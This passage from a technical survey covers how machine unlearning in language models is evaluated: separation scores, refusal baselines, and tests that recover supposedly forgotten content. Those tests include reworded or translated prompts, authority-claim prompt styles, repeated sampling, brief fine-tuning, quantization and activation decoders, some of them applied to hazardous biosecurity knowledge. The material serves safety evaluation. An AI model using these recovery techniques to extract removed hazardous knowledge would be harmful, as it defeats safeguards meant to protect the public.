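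RMU's separation is still higher than the original Llama model's (0.31 versus 0.18), because HelpScore rose by 0.26 while HarmScore rose by 0.13. The extra helpfulness almost certainly comes from training on GPT-5's benign answers, since the retain-only model gained even more from them. The unlearned model is more harmful than the original, but a reader who saw only the separation scores could conclude that unlearning had made it safer.

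The original model's HelpScore of 0.26 is very low for a working chat model answering questions such as how to protect data on a network. The judge may give higher scores to answers in GPT-5's style, or the generation settings may have cut answers short. An evaluator should read a sample of these answers before using the original model as a baseline for helpfulness.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu et al., 2026) compared the removal of injected and pretrained knowledge in models that process both images and text. Under NPO with identical settings, knowledge added by fine-tuning dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The paper also points out that a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge simply by restoring the earlier parameters. In ConceptGuard, restoring the original model and training it on the benign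 answers alone produces the retain-only model, which beats every unlearning method. The benchmark therefore matches the situation of a developer who has inherited a badly fine-tuned model and cannot get the original. It is weaker evidence about unlearning hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

### Effects of model size, concept and forget set size

Kale and Harris tested Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Before any training, the larger models' answers overlapped more with the benign references (HelpQA scores of 0.18, 0.27 and 0.39) and less with the harmful ones (0.21, 0.09 and 0.04). After gradient ascent, the HelpQA scores fell to 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12. The larger models still scored slightly higher, but the largest lost the greatest share of its original score.

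UNDIAL has a separation of 0.02 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.24 on Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that UNDIAL works better on larger models, but the two models come from different developers and had different training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. Kale and Harris conclude more cautiously that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the unlearning method.

The score also depends on how concepts are weighted. The next table compares the usual score, which weights every pair equally, with an average that weights every concept equally.

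| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, by pair | Llama-3.1-8B, by concept | Qwen-2.5-3B, by pair | Qwen-2.5-3B, by concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| RMU | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

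On Qwen, RMU leads SimNPO by 0.01 when every pair has equal weight, but trails it by 0.02 when every concept has equal weight. On Llama, weighting concepts equally instead of pairs raises RMU's advantage over the original model from 0.13 to 0.27. Averaging by concept keeps cybersecurity from dominating the result, but it also gives a concept with a handful of pairs as much weight as one with 302.

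Results for individual concepts are even less stable. In the paper's first version, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for both RMU and SimNPO on Qwen, but among the three worst for both on Llama. Kale and Harris also found large differences between methods on anonymity and social media, and suggest that concepts rooted in human behaviour are harder to unlearn uniformly. Some of this variation may be noise. If errors in the two scores are independent, sampling error alone can move a concept's separation by up to about 0.2 in either direction with 50 pairs, and by up to about 0.36 with 15 pairs.

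Shrinking the forget set raised separation slightly for every method and model and left the ranking largely unchanged. Kale and Harris attribute most of the gain to the retain set, which influences training more when there is less to forget and so makes the answers more helpful. A small forget set can therefore make a method look better at separating harmful from benign uses without improving its forgetting.

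### Style, familiar queries and settings

GPT-3.5 wrote all the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote all the benign ones, so a method could learn to suppress GPT-3.5's style instead of harmful content. The risk is greatest for HarmMem and HelpRet, because the model is given the first 64 tokens of the answer, which carry its style. The risk is smaller for the other four scores, because GPT-5 wrote both the harmful and the benign queries. To test this, an evaluator could have one model rewrite all the answers in the same style, repeat the unlearning and check whether separation falls.

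Many benign queries in a dataset like this ask about protection or detection, and such wording may reveal that they are benign. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models recognise harmless prompts with explicit protective wording and almost never refuse them. Models refused its harmless prompts with ambiguous, educational or narrative wording 18–20% of the time. A request to write a port scanner for a class would be a harder test than a question about how to defend a network, because it sounds more like an attacker's request.

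The test queries also stay close to the training data, because GPT-5 wrote each one from an answer that the developer used in fine-tuning and unlearning. The results therefore do not show how the model treats new requests. Chew and colleagues found that evaluating on training examples can make both forgetting and retention look better than they are. The developer could fix this by leaving about ten of ConceptGuard's 68 concepts out of unlearning and testing the model on them afterwards. These concepts should still appear in the initial fine-tuning, because otherwise the model would have no harmful behaviour on them to unlearn.

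Untuned settings weaken the comparison between methods. Kale and Harris used the code framework described in *OpenUnlearning* (2025) and mostly kept its defaults. They list one configuration each for gradient ascent, SimNPO and UNDIAL. For RMU, they list ranges of values and a small search over layers, which may have helped it take the lead. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) warns that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another. In one comparison by Chew and colleagues, RMU clearly beat a simpler method at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but lost by a wide margin at $5\times10^{-5}$. Shkabrii and colleagues compare methods more fairly by running each one with many configurations and reporting the best available trade-offs.

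Kale and Harris also do not make clear how many times they ran each experiment. They mention averages over three random seeds in the setup but a single run in the limitations section. Sampling error over 2,583 pairs is at most about 0.03 either way, again if errors in the two scores are independent, but this does not account for differences between training runs. RMU's lead of 0.01 on Qwen is too small to be meaningful, and even its lead of 0.07 on Llama needs repeated runs to confirm it. The gap of 0.31 between RMU and the retain-only model is much harder to explain by chance.

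Kale and Harris did not try to recover the harmful behaviour through adversarial prompts or further training, so their results can support only the claim that a model has stopped producing harmful answers.

### Failures hidden by the average

ConceptGuard pairs each harmful query with a benign one, but contextual separation does not use the pairing. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 benign queries well and gives harmful answers to 20 of the 100 matching harmful ones. Its separation is 0.50 regardless of which pairs contain the failures, but the number of pairs it handles correctly can range from 50 to 70. It handles 50 if all 20 harmful answers belong to pairs whose benign query it answered well, and 70 if they all belong to pairs whose benign query it failed. The evaluator can compute this count from the judge's existing scores.

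Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, use this kind of measure. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, starting from PKU-SafeRLHF, with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of each task. Their triplet safety score counts a set only if the model gives a safe answer to all three:

$$\text{TripletSafety}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i^{\text{benign}}\,S_i^{\text{ambiguous}}\,S_i^{\text{malicious}}$$

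Here $N$ is the number of sets, and $S$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers about equally often overall, but GPT-5.4 had the higher triplet safety. A model that refuses every prompt would have perfect triplet safety, so the evaluator also needs a helpfulness score.

Each ConceptGuard query has a clearly harmful or clearly benign purpose, but real users often don't state theirs. The ambiguous prompts cover this case. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models five wordings of each ambiguous request. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the requests and unsafe for 21%, and safety varied with the wording for the rest. General answers without step-by-step detail were unsafe 58% of the time, while answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe 19% of the time. None of these models had undergone unlearning, so the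 figures show only that ambiguous prompts are hard. The judge also rated harm on these prompts 0.71 points lower than human annotators did on a scale from 0 to 3, so the true unsafe rates may be higher.

### Refusal training as a comparison

Refusal training suits ConceptGuard's goal. A model that can still explain how to defend a network must keep much of what an attacker would want to know. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that models can rebuild harmful capabilities from the benign knowledge they retain. If most of the knowledge has to stay, the developer mainly wants the model to respond differently to different purposes, and refusal training does this directly. It also takes few resources and is familiar. An unlearning method that separates harmful from benign uses less well than refusal training needs another advantage, such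 as resistance to attack, to justify its use.

On Llama, refusal training reached a separation of 0.43 and RMU reached 0.31, but the two started from different models. RMU had to undo harmful training that had raised HarmScore to 0.65, whereas refusal training started from the original model, which scored 0.08 and had little harm to suppress.

The retain-only model also started from the original model and learned the same benign answers, but without refusals. It reached the same HarmScore of 0.05, so adding refusals brought no measurable safety gain in this test. It also lowered HelpScore from 0.67 to 0.48, probably because the model began to refuse or shorten benign answers. Refusal training might still work well on the harmful fine-tuned model, but the experiment does not test that.

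The brief refusals are also a weak version of safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares refusal training with training that rewards the most helpful answer that is still safe. The safe-completion model answered ambiguous prompts more safely, and its safe answers were more helpful. However, Kale and Harris gave refusal training unusually good data, since every refused prompt had a benign counterpart. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that adding such pairs to refusal training sharply reduced needless refusals.

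*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a comparison of methods applied to the same model, Zephyr. It compares a version given DPO refusal training on hazardous topics from WMDP with RMU and NPO versions.

| Zephyr | WMDP biosecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% |
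| NPO with retain loss | 29.5% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training with DPO | 27.9% | 49.7% |

All three methods brought biosecurity accuracy close to chance, but refusal training with DPO did the most damage to general knowledge and RMU the least. Attacks later recovered much of the lost accuracy from all three models. The low biosecurity score after DPO is surprising, since Fan and colleagues found that models trained to refuse usually still prefer the correct letter. This may be because Łucki and colleagues used the full correct option as the rejected answer, so DPO lowered the probability of the answer itself as well as teaching the model to refuse.

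This test did not pair harmful questions with benign ones on the same concept, so it cannot show which approach better separates the two uses. An evaluator could find out by applying refusal training to ConceptGuard's harmful fine-tuned model, with the same benign data and tuning effort as the unlearning methods. The evaluator would then test every resulting model on concepts left out of that second stage of training.

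## Testing whether forgotten content can be recovered

A model that no longer answers "Quenby" may still store the town's name in its parameters. Evaluators check for this by rewording the question, sampling many answers, training the model a little further or examining its internal states. The table shows which claim each test can disprove.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Claim that a recovery counts against | Other explanation to rule out |
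|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Asks for the same fact in another form | The model no longer produces the content | Lucky guess or judge error |
| Repeated sampling | Collects many answers to the same question | The model no longer produces the content | Lucky guess among many answers |
| Further training | Fine-tunes the model briefly and asks again | The model no longer holds the content | The training taught the content anew |
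| Reading internal states | Decodes the model's activations or token probabilities | The model no longer holds the content | The decoder learned the answer during the test |

Tests that reword the prompt or sample several answers matter for every model, because any user can do both. Tests that train the model further or examine its internal states matter most when the developer publishes the weights, though some companies also let customers fine-tune private models. Comparing the unlearned model with a retain-only model on any of the four tests shows whether it behaves as if it had never seen the data.

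### Rewording the question

Gupta and colleagues tried to recover forgotten content from their four models on TOFU's 40-question task. A second language model rewrote every question in eight styles, such as role-play, a claim of authority and multiple choice, and revised the prompts that failed. A judge model fine-tuned on TOFU then scored each answer for leakage from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

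| Model | Forget quality | Attack success, all styles | Claim of authority | Multiple choice | Text completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 82.5% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 90.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 87.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| Unprotected model | – | 87.5% | – | – | – |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had a forget quality above 0.91, yet about three quarters of the attacks on them succeeded. RMU had a lower forget quality and leaked almost as often as the unprotected model.

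The success rates depend on an unreliable judge. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing their scores and disagreed with the judge on three. In one of these, the judge gave 0.739 to the SimNPO model's answer that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they are a florist and a game developer. Another answer stated the right fact in a long, repetitive reply and scored 0.190, just below the cutoff. Any cutoff would misclassify at least two of the ten answers. The researchers chose the ten to cover a range of cases, so three in ten is not an estimate of the judge's error rate.

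Gupta and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L over all 1,280 answers. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because stock phrases inflate both scores.

Some of the recovered facts are easy to guess. In the main example of a successful attack, a model unlearned with SimNPO answers that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could infer from his surname. Another recovered fact is that he is male. A retain-only model might get both right, but Gupta and colleagues did not attack one, so we don't know how far below 72.8% its success rate would be. They also don't say whether the unprotected model had been trained on TOFU. If it had not, its 87.5% would come entirely from guesses and judge errors.

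However, guessing cannot explain all of the results, because the NPO model reproduced one 27-word answer from the forget set exactly. This disproves the claim that the model no longer produces the content, although the true leakage rate is uncertain. To estimate that rate, the evaluator should attack a retain-only model with the same styles and number of retries, since every retry gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

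Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without adding any pressure to answer. Only 2.95% of the answers had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese for all four methods. An answer in Japanese shares almost no words with an English reference, so if the reference answers stayed in English, the zeros are weak evidence that the content can't be recovered. Translating the answers back into English before scoring would avoid this problem.

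Rewording a question can also make a model more likely to answer without revealing any more knowledge. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried translations, simpler vocabulary, poems and worked examples from other subjects on models trained to unlearn WMDP. They scored written answers and counted a missing answer as wrong. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions for the plain wording and for whichever rewording raised it most. The gradient ascent method in the table includes a term that keeps the model close to the original on the retain set.

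| Model | Plain wording, all questions | Plain wording, answered questions | Best rewording, all questions | Best rewording, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 71.0% | 71.0% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 3.0% | 59.4% | 37.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 10.8% | 29.6% | 21.3% | 30.4% |
| Zephyr, original | 66.3% | 66.5% | – | – |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 18.5% | 68.9% | 25.4% | 33.3% |
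| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% | 39.1% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

Translating the questions into Hindi raised the accuracy of Llama with gradient ascent from 3.0% to 37.4%. Most of this increase came from the model answering more often. It answered about 5% of the plain questions and 77% of the Hindi ones, based on dividing overall accuracy by accuracy on answered questions. But 49% of its answers to the Hindi questions were correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model retained much of the knowledge.

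Rewording also roughly doubled RMU's accuracy on Llama, from 10.8% to 21.3%. But accuracy on answered questions barely changed, from 29.6% to 30.4%, so the gain came mostly from the model guessing more often. An evaluator who compared only the overall scores would report a recovery in both cases.

Zephyr's results are harder to interpret because its best rewording after gradient ascent was a translation into Bengali, and the original model may also do badly in that language. Evaluations should therefore test the original model on every rewording too.

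### Sampling many answers

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Chat services usually sample instead, so a less likely token sometimes comes up and the same question can get different answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the worst leakage expected among $k$ sampled answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

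Here $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten content answer $j$ reveals. If each answer either leaks or does not, and leaks independently with probability $p$, this becomes

$$\text{leak@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each answer has a 2% chance of leaking forgotten content, a user who asks once will probably see no leak, but a user who asks 100 times has about an 87% chance ($1-0.98^{100}$) of seeing at least one.

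To estimate the score for one question, the evaluator samples $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the number $c$ that leak:

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 leaks in 200 answers, the estimate for $k=10$ is 19%. Because the formula uses all 200 answers, its estimate is more stable than one from a single batch of ten. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the measurement 25 times on one model and found a standard deviation of only 0.007 at $k=128$. Generating and scoring 200 answers to each of 400 TOFU questions took them about 40 minutes.

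The evaluator has to calculate leak@k for each question before averaging. Suppose 2% of all answers to 100 questions leak. If every question leaks 2% of the time, the average leak@100 is 0.87. If two questions always leak and the other 98 never do, the average is 0.02.

The average leak rate per answer can also hide changes that offset each other. On TOFU, the NPO model leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. With sampling, the rate rose from 0% to 10.7% on questions that had been safe under greedy decoding and fell from 100% to 62.4% on the rest.

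In the main TOFU test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 20 authors. An inference model checked whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
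| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

NPO scores 0.745, compared with 0.622 for the retain-only model. The retain-only model never saw the authors, but with 128 attempts it guesses most of the answers at least once. Only the excess over its score is evidence of remaining knowledge. That excess is 0.264 for the original model and 0.123 for NPO, so by this measure NPO removed about half of it.

BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO that ranks the forget and retain losses instead of adding them (and is unrelated to the BLUR benchmark), scored below the retain-only model. RULE, the paper's own method, scored far below the retain-only model. During unlearning, RULE samples the model's answers and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. The resulting model avoids even the guesses that a retain-only model would make. That supports a claim that it no longer produces the content, but not that it behaves as if it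 had never seen the data. RULE also trained on the test questions and found leaks with the same inference model that scored the test, so the evaluator would need new questions and a different scorer to confirm the result.

On MUSE News, the evaluator samples answers to 100 questions about the forgotten articles and checks how many words of each correct answer appear in them. Increasing the number of sampled answers per question from one to 128 raised the score from 0.38 to 0.97 for the original model, from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO and from 0.15 to 0.68 for RULE. Some of this increase again comes from guessing. In published examples, the retain-only model also produced the correct numbers for a renamed bus route and for job cuts at Vodafone after enough attempts.

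On WMDP, leakage from the RMU model rose with the number of samples, but NPO's accuracy stayed at 26%. Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor basis for leak@k, because a model guessing randomly among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also had the models write their answers without seeing the options. RMU still leaked more as sampling became more random. NPO leaked nothing, but its answers were gibberish.

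Sampling settings also affect how much forgotten content leaks. Many services sample only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, called top-p. On TOFU, leakage grew quickly with the number of sampled answers when top-p was 1.0, which allows every token, but hardly grew when it was 0.2. Evaluators should test the settings that the deployed model will use, and also the least restrictive ones if users can change them.

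### Further training

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) further trained unlearned models on text related to the forgotten content that did not contain the answers to the test questions. For WMDP, they used general paragraphs on topics connected to some of the questions, and GPT-4 then rated Zephyr's written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. For copyrighted text, a Llama 2 model memorised an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned it. The further training used general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt. The model then had to complete 15 passages, and its completions were scored with ROUGE-L.

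| Method | WMDP, unlearned | WMDP, after further training | Harry Potter, unlearned | Harry Potter, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original | 2.19 | 6.14 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

Before unlearning, the scores were 5.92 on WMDP and 0.84 on Harry Potter, so further training restored most or all of the original performance on WMDP. Part of that rise may reflect better writing, because an unlearned model that produces gibberish gets a rating near 1, and almost any training on ordinary text could make its answers more readable.

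The Harry Potter result is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model cannot learn the next forty words of a particular passage from general facts about Ron Weasley. A test on TOFU supports the same conclusion. The training text left out one book title for each forgotten author, but after light unlearning the models still recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made recovery harder.

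An experiment by Hu and colleagues with lists of common names suggests how this works. They trained a model to memorise lists in which "Mark" sometimes followed "Anthony", made it unlearn them, then trained it further using only lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model produced "Mark" in every test. If it had appeared three times, the model did so in 23% of tests, and if only once, never. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the link between them. In the same way, training a model on the title *The Brass Orchard* might bring back Quenby.

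RMU gave mixed results. Hu and colleagues found it easy to restore its multiple-choice accuracy, but could not get it to complete forgotten sentences.

### Telling recovery from new learning

Feng and colleagues, whose comparison of answer formats appears above, argue that some recovery tests give the model so much information that it learns the content again. A correct answer on such a test does not show that the model still had the knowledge before the test. They recommend tests that add as little information as possible.

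The objection applies to the first of the two training tests that Fan and colleagues ran on their twelve WMDP methods. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for 100 steps on the biosecurity forget set, so accuracy could rise because the model learned again from the papers behind the test questions. In the second test, they fine-tuned each unlearned model for 250 steps on school mathematics, film review sentiment and logical relations between sentences, none of which teaches virology.

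Training on the forget set and training on unrelated data both weakened the unlearning, and training on the forget set did more damage. The methods also ranked differently on the two tests. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted training on the forget set better than RMU did, but NPO resisted unrelated training less well than RMU when measured with multiple-choice questions. Versions designed for robustness, such as NPO+SAM and TAR, did better on both tests, while RMU+LAT showed no consistent gain over RMU. Resistance to jailbreak prompts was more closely associated with resistance to training on the forget set than with resistance to unrelated training.

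A second paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, shows new learning more directly. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained unlearned MUSE News models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, then had them complete passages from it.

| Method | Passage score, unlearned | Passage score, after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
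| NPO+SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

The original model scored 56.3. Gradient difference and SimNPO ended well above that, so at least part of their final scores must come from new learning during the test. The other methods' scores may include new learning too.

The control is to give a retain-only model exactly the same further training and compare the two:

$$\text{recovered}=s(\text{unlearned, after training})-s(\text{retain-only, after training})$$

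Here $s$ is the score on questions left out of the further training. Suppose the evaluator trains both models on five of the twenty Verrill pairs and asks about the other fifteen. If the unlearned model answers ten correctly and the retain-only model answers three, the difference of seven is evidence that knowledge remained in the unlearned model. If both answer ten correctly, the five pairs were enough to teach or suggest the answers.

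For knowledge from pretraining, the evaluator can instead choose training text that does not contain the answers. The evaluator can also separately check the questions the original model got wrong. If the retrained model answers many of them correctly, the further training has taught it something new.

Doshi and Cooper Stickland fine-tuned their unlearned models for 1,000 steps on general web pages, which could hardly have taught the models the answers. In most cases, 100 steps were enough for a full recovery. The table gives WMDP accuracy.

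| Model | Biosecurity, unlearned | Biosecurity, after web text | Biosecurity, original | Cybersecurity, after web text | Cybersecurity, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 3.0% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 47.1% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 10.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 46.8% | 46.6% |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 18.5% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 41.8% | 42.0% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 41.1% | 42.0% |

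Every model returned to within two points of its original accuracy. If the models had been learning the material anew, all eight would be unlikely to end up so close to their original scores, so they almost certainly still held the knowledge. Rewording the questions had recovered almost nothing from the RMU model on Llama, so an evaluator who used only that test would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge had been removed.

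Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, and it adds no information. Fan and colleagues found that reducing an NPO model to 4 bits per parameter raised its score on the MUSE Harry Potter questions from 2.1 to 30.3. The retain-only model in the MUSE paper scored 28.9 on these questions, so the quantized model's score is roughly what the fan wiki alone would explain. NPO had pushed the score below that level, and quantization reversed the excess drop rather than recovering forgotten content.

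RMU's score on the same questions fell from 24.4 to 8.2 after quantization. Its score on retained material also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the model had become worse in general. A quantization test therefore needs to measure performance on retained material as well. On WMDP, the accuracy of both methods changed by no more than one point.

### Reading internal states

A model's last layer turns its internal activations $r$ into a score for every token by calculating $Wr+b$, where $W$ and $b$ are fixed after training. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the activations in some direction $v$ does only that, the direction can carry information that never affects the output:

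$$Wv=\lambda\mathbf{1}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{softmax}\big(W(r+sv)+b\big)=\text{softmax}(Wr+b)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\lambda$ and $s$ are any numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) use this to prove that a model's output can contain no information about a fact that its activations still contain. The proof doesn't show that unlearning methods cause this.

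To test whether forgotten content can be recovered in practice, they trained a separate decoder on the activations at each layer of an unlearned model. Each decoder was trained to write the answers to 80% of the forget questions and tested on the other 20%. On TOFU, MUSE News and WMDP, the decoders generally recovered more than the models' own outputs revealed. For example, an NPO model gave the wrong year for an event in a news article, but a decoder on an earlier layer gave the right one. On WMDP, the decoders recovered more from RMU than from NPO or SimNPO, even though the linear probe in the original WMDP paper had found little in RMU.

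The experiment needs stricter controls before it can show how much the model itself still held. For Llama 2, a decoder of this kind has about 131 million adjustable weights, but the MUSE News questions provide only 80 training examples. On TOFU, a random split puts questions about the same author in both the training and test data, so a decoder that learns an author's genre from one question could use it to answer another. Splitting the questions by author would prevent this. The evaluator should also train the same decoder on a retain-only model and count only the difference between the two models' results as leakage. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not make this comparison.

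The paper's own unlearning method, PARS, trains the model to resist such decoders. It leaked least after further training on MUSE News, as the table above shows. On TOFU, it tied with NPO at 20.4. The paper's text reports larger improvements than its tables support. For instance, it says PARS reduced the passage score after further training by 61% relative to NPO+SAM, but the tables show a fall from 41.3 to 26.8, which is 35%.

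Private data with random values allows a cleaner test. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and gave each a birth year, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit insurance number. They trained a model on 6,400 question-and-answer pairs about these details, then applied five unlearning methods to a subset.

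Gradient ascent pushes the right answer down the model's ranking, sometimes to the bottom. An evaluator can therefore try to recover the answer by restricting the ranking to letters and digits and choosing the least likely characters. When gradient ascent included a term that kept the model close to the original on the retain set, the model usually answered direct questions with nonsense, but choosing the least likely characters recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes. The same reversal occurs on multiple-choice tests when a model ranks the right option last.

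Neither new learning nor guessing can explain this result. The test does not train the model or show it any answers. The format of three letters and three digits allows 17.6 million combinations, and random guesses would match only about 7% of individual characters. Hu and colleagues also found that quantization recovered little of this private data, so a model can pass one recovery test and fail another.

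An evaluator who injects the content before unlearning can use the same idea by adding a random code to each record to be forgotten. If Verrill's record includes a made-up membership number, a model that never saw it has almost no chance of producing it, but might well guess his genre or gender. The evaluator should leave the codes out of any further training and give each record a different one, so a decoder cannot learn one person's code from another's.

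## Combining scores and ranking methods across datasets

Scores from different datasets have different targets. A harmful rate should fall to zero, WMDP accuracy should fall to 25% and no further, and MMLU accuracy should stay where it was. On TOFU and MUSE, the target is whatever a retain-only model scores. A plain average of these numbers has no clear meaning and hides the individual scores, so the evaluator should first list each score with its target. Readers can still compute an average from that list.

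### One method on four datasets

In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang and colleagues tested their method, HGU, on TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and PKU-SafeRLHF. HGU looks for statements in the model's answers that trusted documents do not support and traces them to 1% of the neurons in each layer. It then trains small gates to weaken those neurons, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. The table compares HGU with RapidUn, which reweights parameters by their influence and was usually the closest competitor.

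| Test | Target | Original | RapidUn | HGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors, utility | Original's score | Not given | 0.602 | 0.648 |
| TOFU, 20 authors, forgetting | Retain-only score | Not given | 0.826 | 0.892 |
| MUSE News, mean of six scores | Not given | Not given | 0.697 | 0.742 |
| MUSE Books, mean of six scores | Not given | Not given | 0.661 | 0.707 |
| WMDP biosecurity | 25% | 63.4% | 25.9% | 24.8% |
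| WMDP cybersecurity | 25% | 45.8% | 24.8% | 24.6% |
| WMDP chemistry | 25% | 48.6% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| MMLU | 58.6% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmful rate | 0% | 31.8% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, attack success rate | 0% | 28.5% | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | 43.1% | 43.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| Helpfulness on benign prompts | 100 | 100 | 93.6 | 95.4 |

HGU cut the harmful rate by almost four fifths without lowering the TruthfulQA score. Its lead over RapidUn, 6.8% to 7.5%, is much less certain. The paper does not identify the judge or give the number of prompts. If each model had answered different prompts, distinguishing the two rates would take about 10,000 answers per model. The TOFU and MUSE results come from Llama models and the others from Zephyr, so no single model passed all four tests.

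None of these rows shows how much forgotten content can be recovered. In a separate test, jailbreak and extraction prompts recovered 38.4% of it from HGU and 53.6% from NPO, by the paper's own measure.

To compare forgetting across scales, the evaluator can calculate how far each score $s$ moved from the original model towards its target:

$$g=\frac{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{unlearned}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{target}}}$$

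A $g$ of 0 means no change, 1 means the model reached the target, and anything above 1 means it overshot. HGU gets 1.01 on biosecurity, 1.02 on cybersecurity and 0.79 on the harmful rate. Readers can't calculate $g$ for TOFU or MUSE because the paper gives no scores for the original or retain-only models. $g$ is also unstable when the original model is already close to the target. If a chat model answers only 2% of prompts harmfully and the target is 0%, a drop of one percentage point gives $g=0.5$.

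Ranking methods by lowest accuracy instead of closeness to a target can reverse their order. In the auxiliary WMDP task on physics, law and economics, Zhang and colleagues treated lower accuracy as better, which put HGU first with 14.6%, 15.3% and 14.2%. If the target were the chance level of 25%, FALCON, which edits activations, would rank first with 24.5%, 25.2% and 24.8%, and HGU would rank last. Averages also hide uneven effects on the material to retain. After HGU removed law, accuracy on that material fell from 71.3% to 48.9%, but in the economics test it rose from 45.6% to 52.7%.

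### Arithmetic and harmonic means

For utility $U$ and forgetting $F$, the two common averages are

$$\text{arithmetic}=\frac{U+F}{2},\qquad \text{harmonic}=\frac{2UF}{U+F}$$

The arithmetic mean lets a high score make up for a low one. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score and is zero if either score is zero. The next table shows both means for HGU's results on TOFU with 20 authors to forget. "GD" marks methods that include a retain loss, and "KL" marks methods that keep predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

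| Method | Utility | Forgetting | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGU | 0.6483 | 0.8915 | 0.7699 | 0.751 |
| GA+GD | 0.5592 | 0.9346 | 0.7469 | 0.700 |
| RapidUn | 0.6015 | 0.8257 | 0.7136 | 0.696 |
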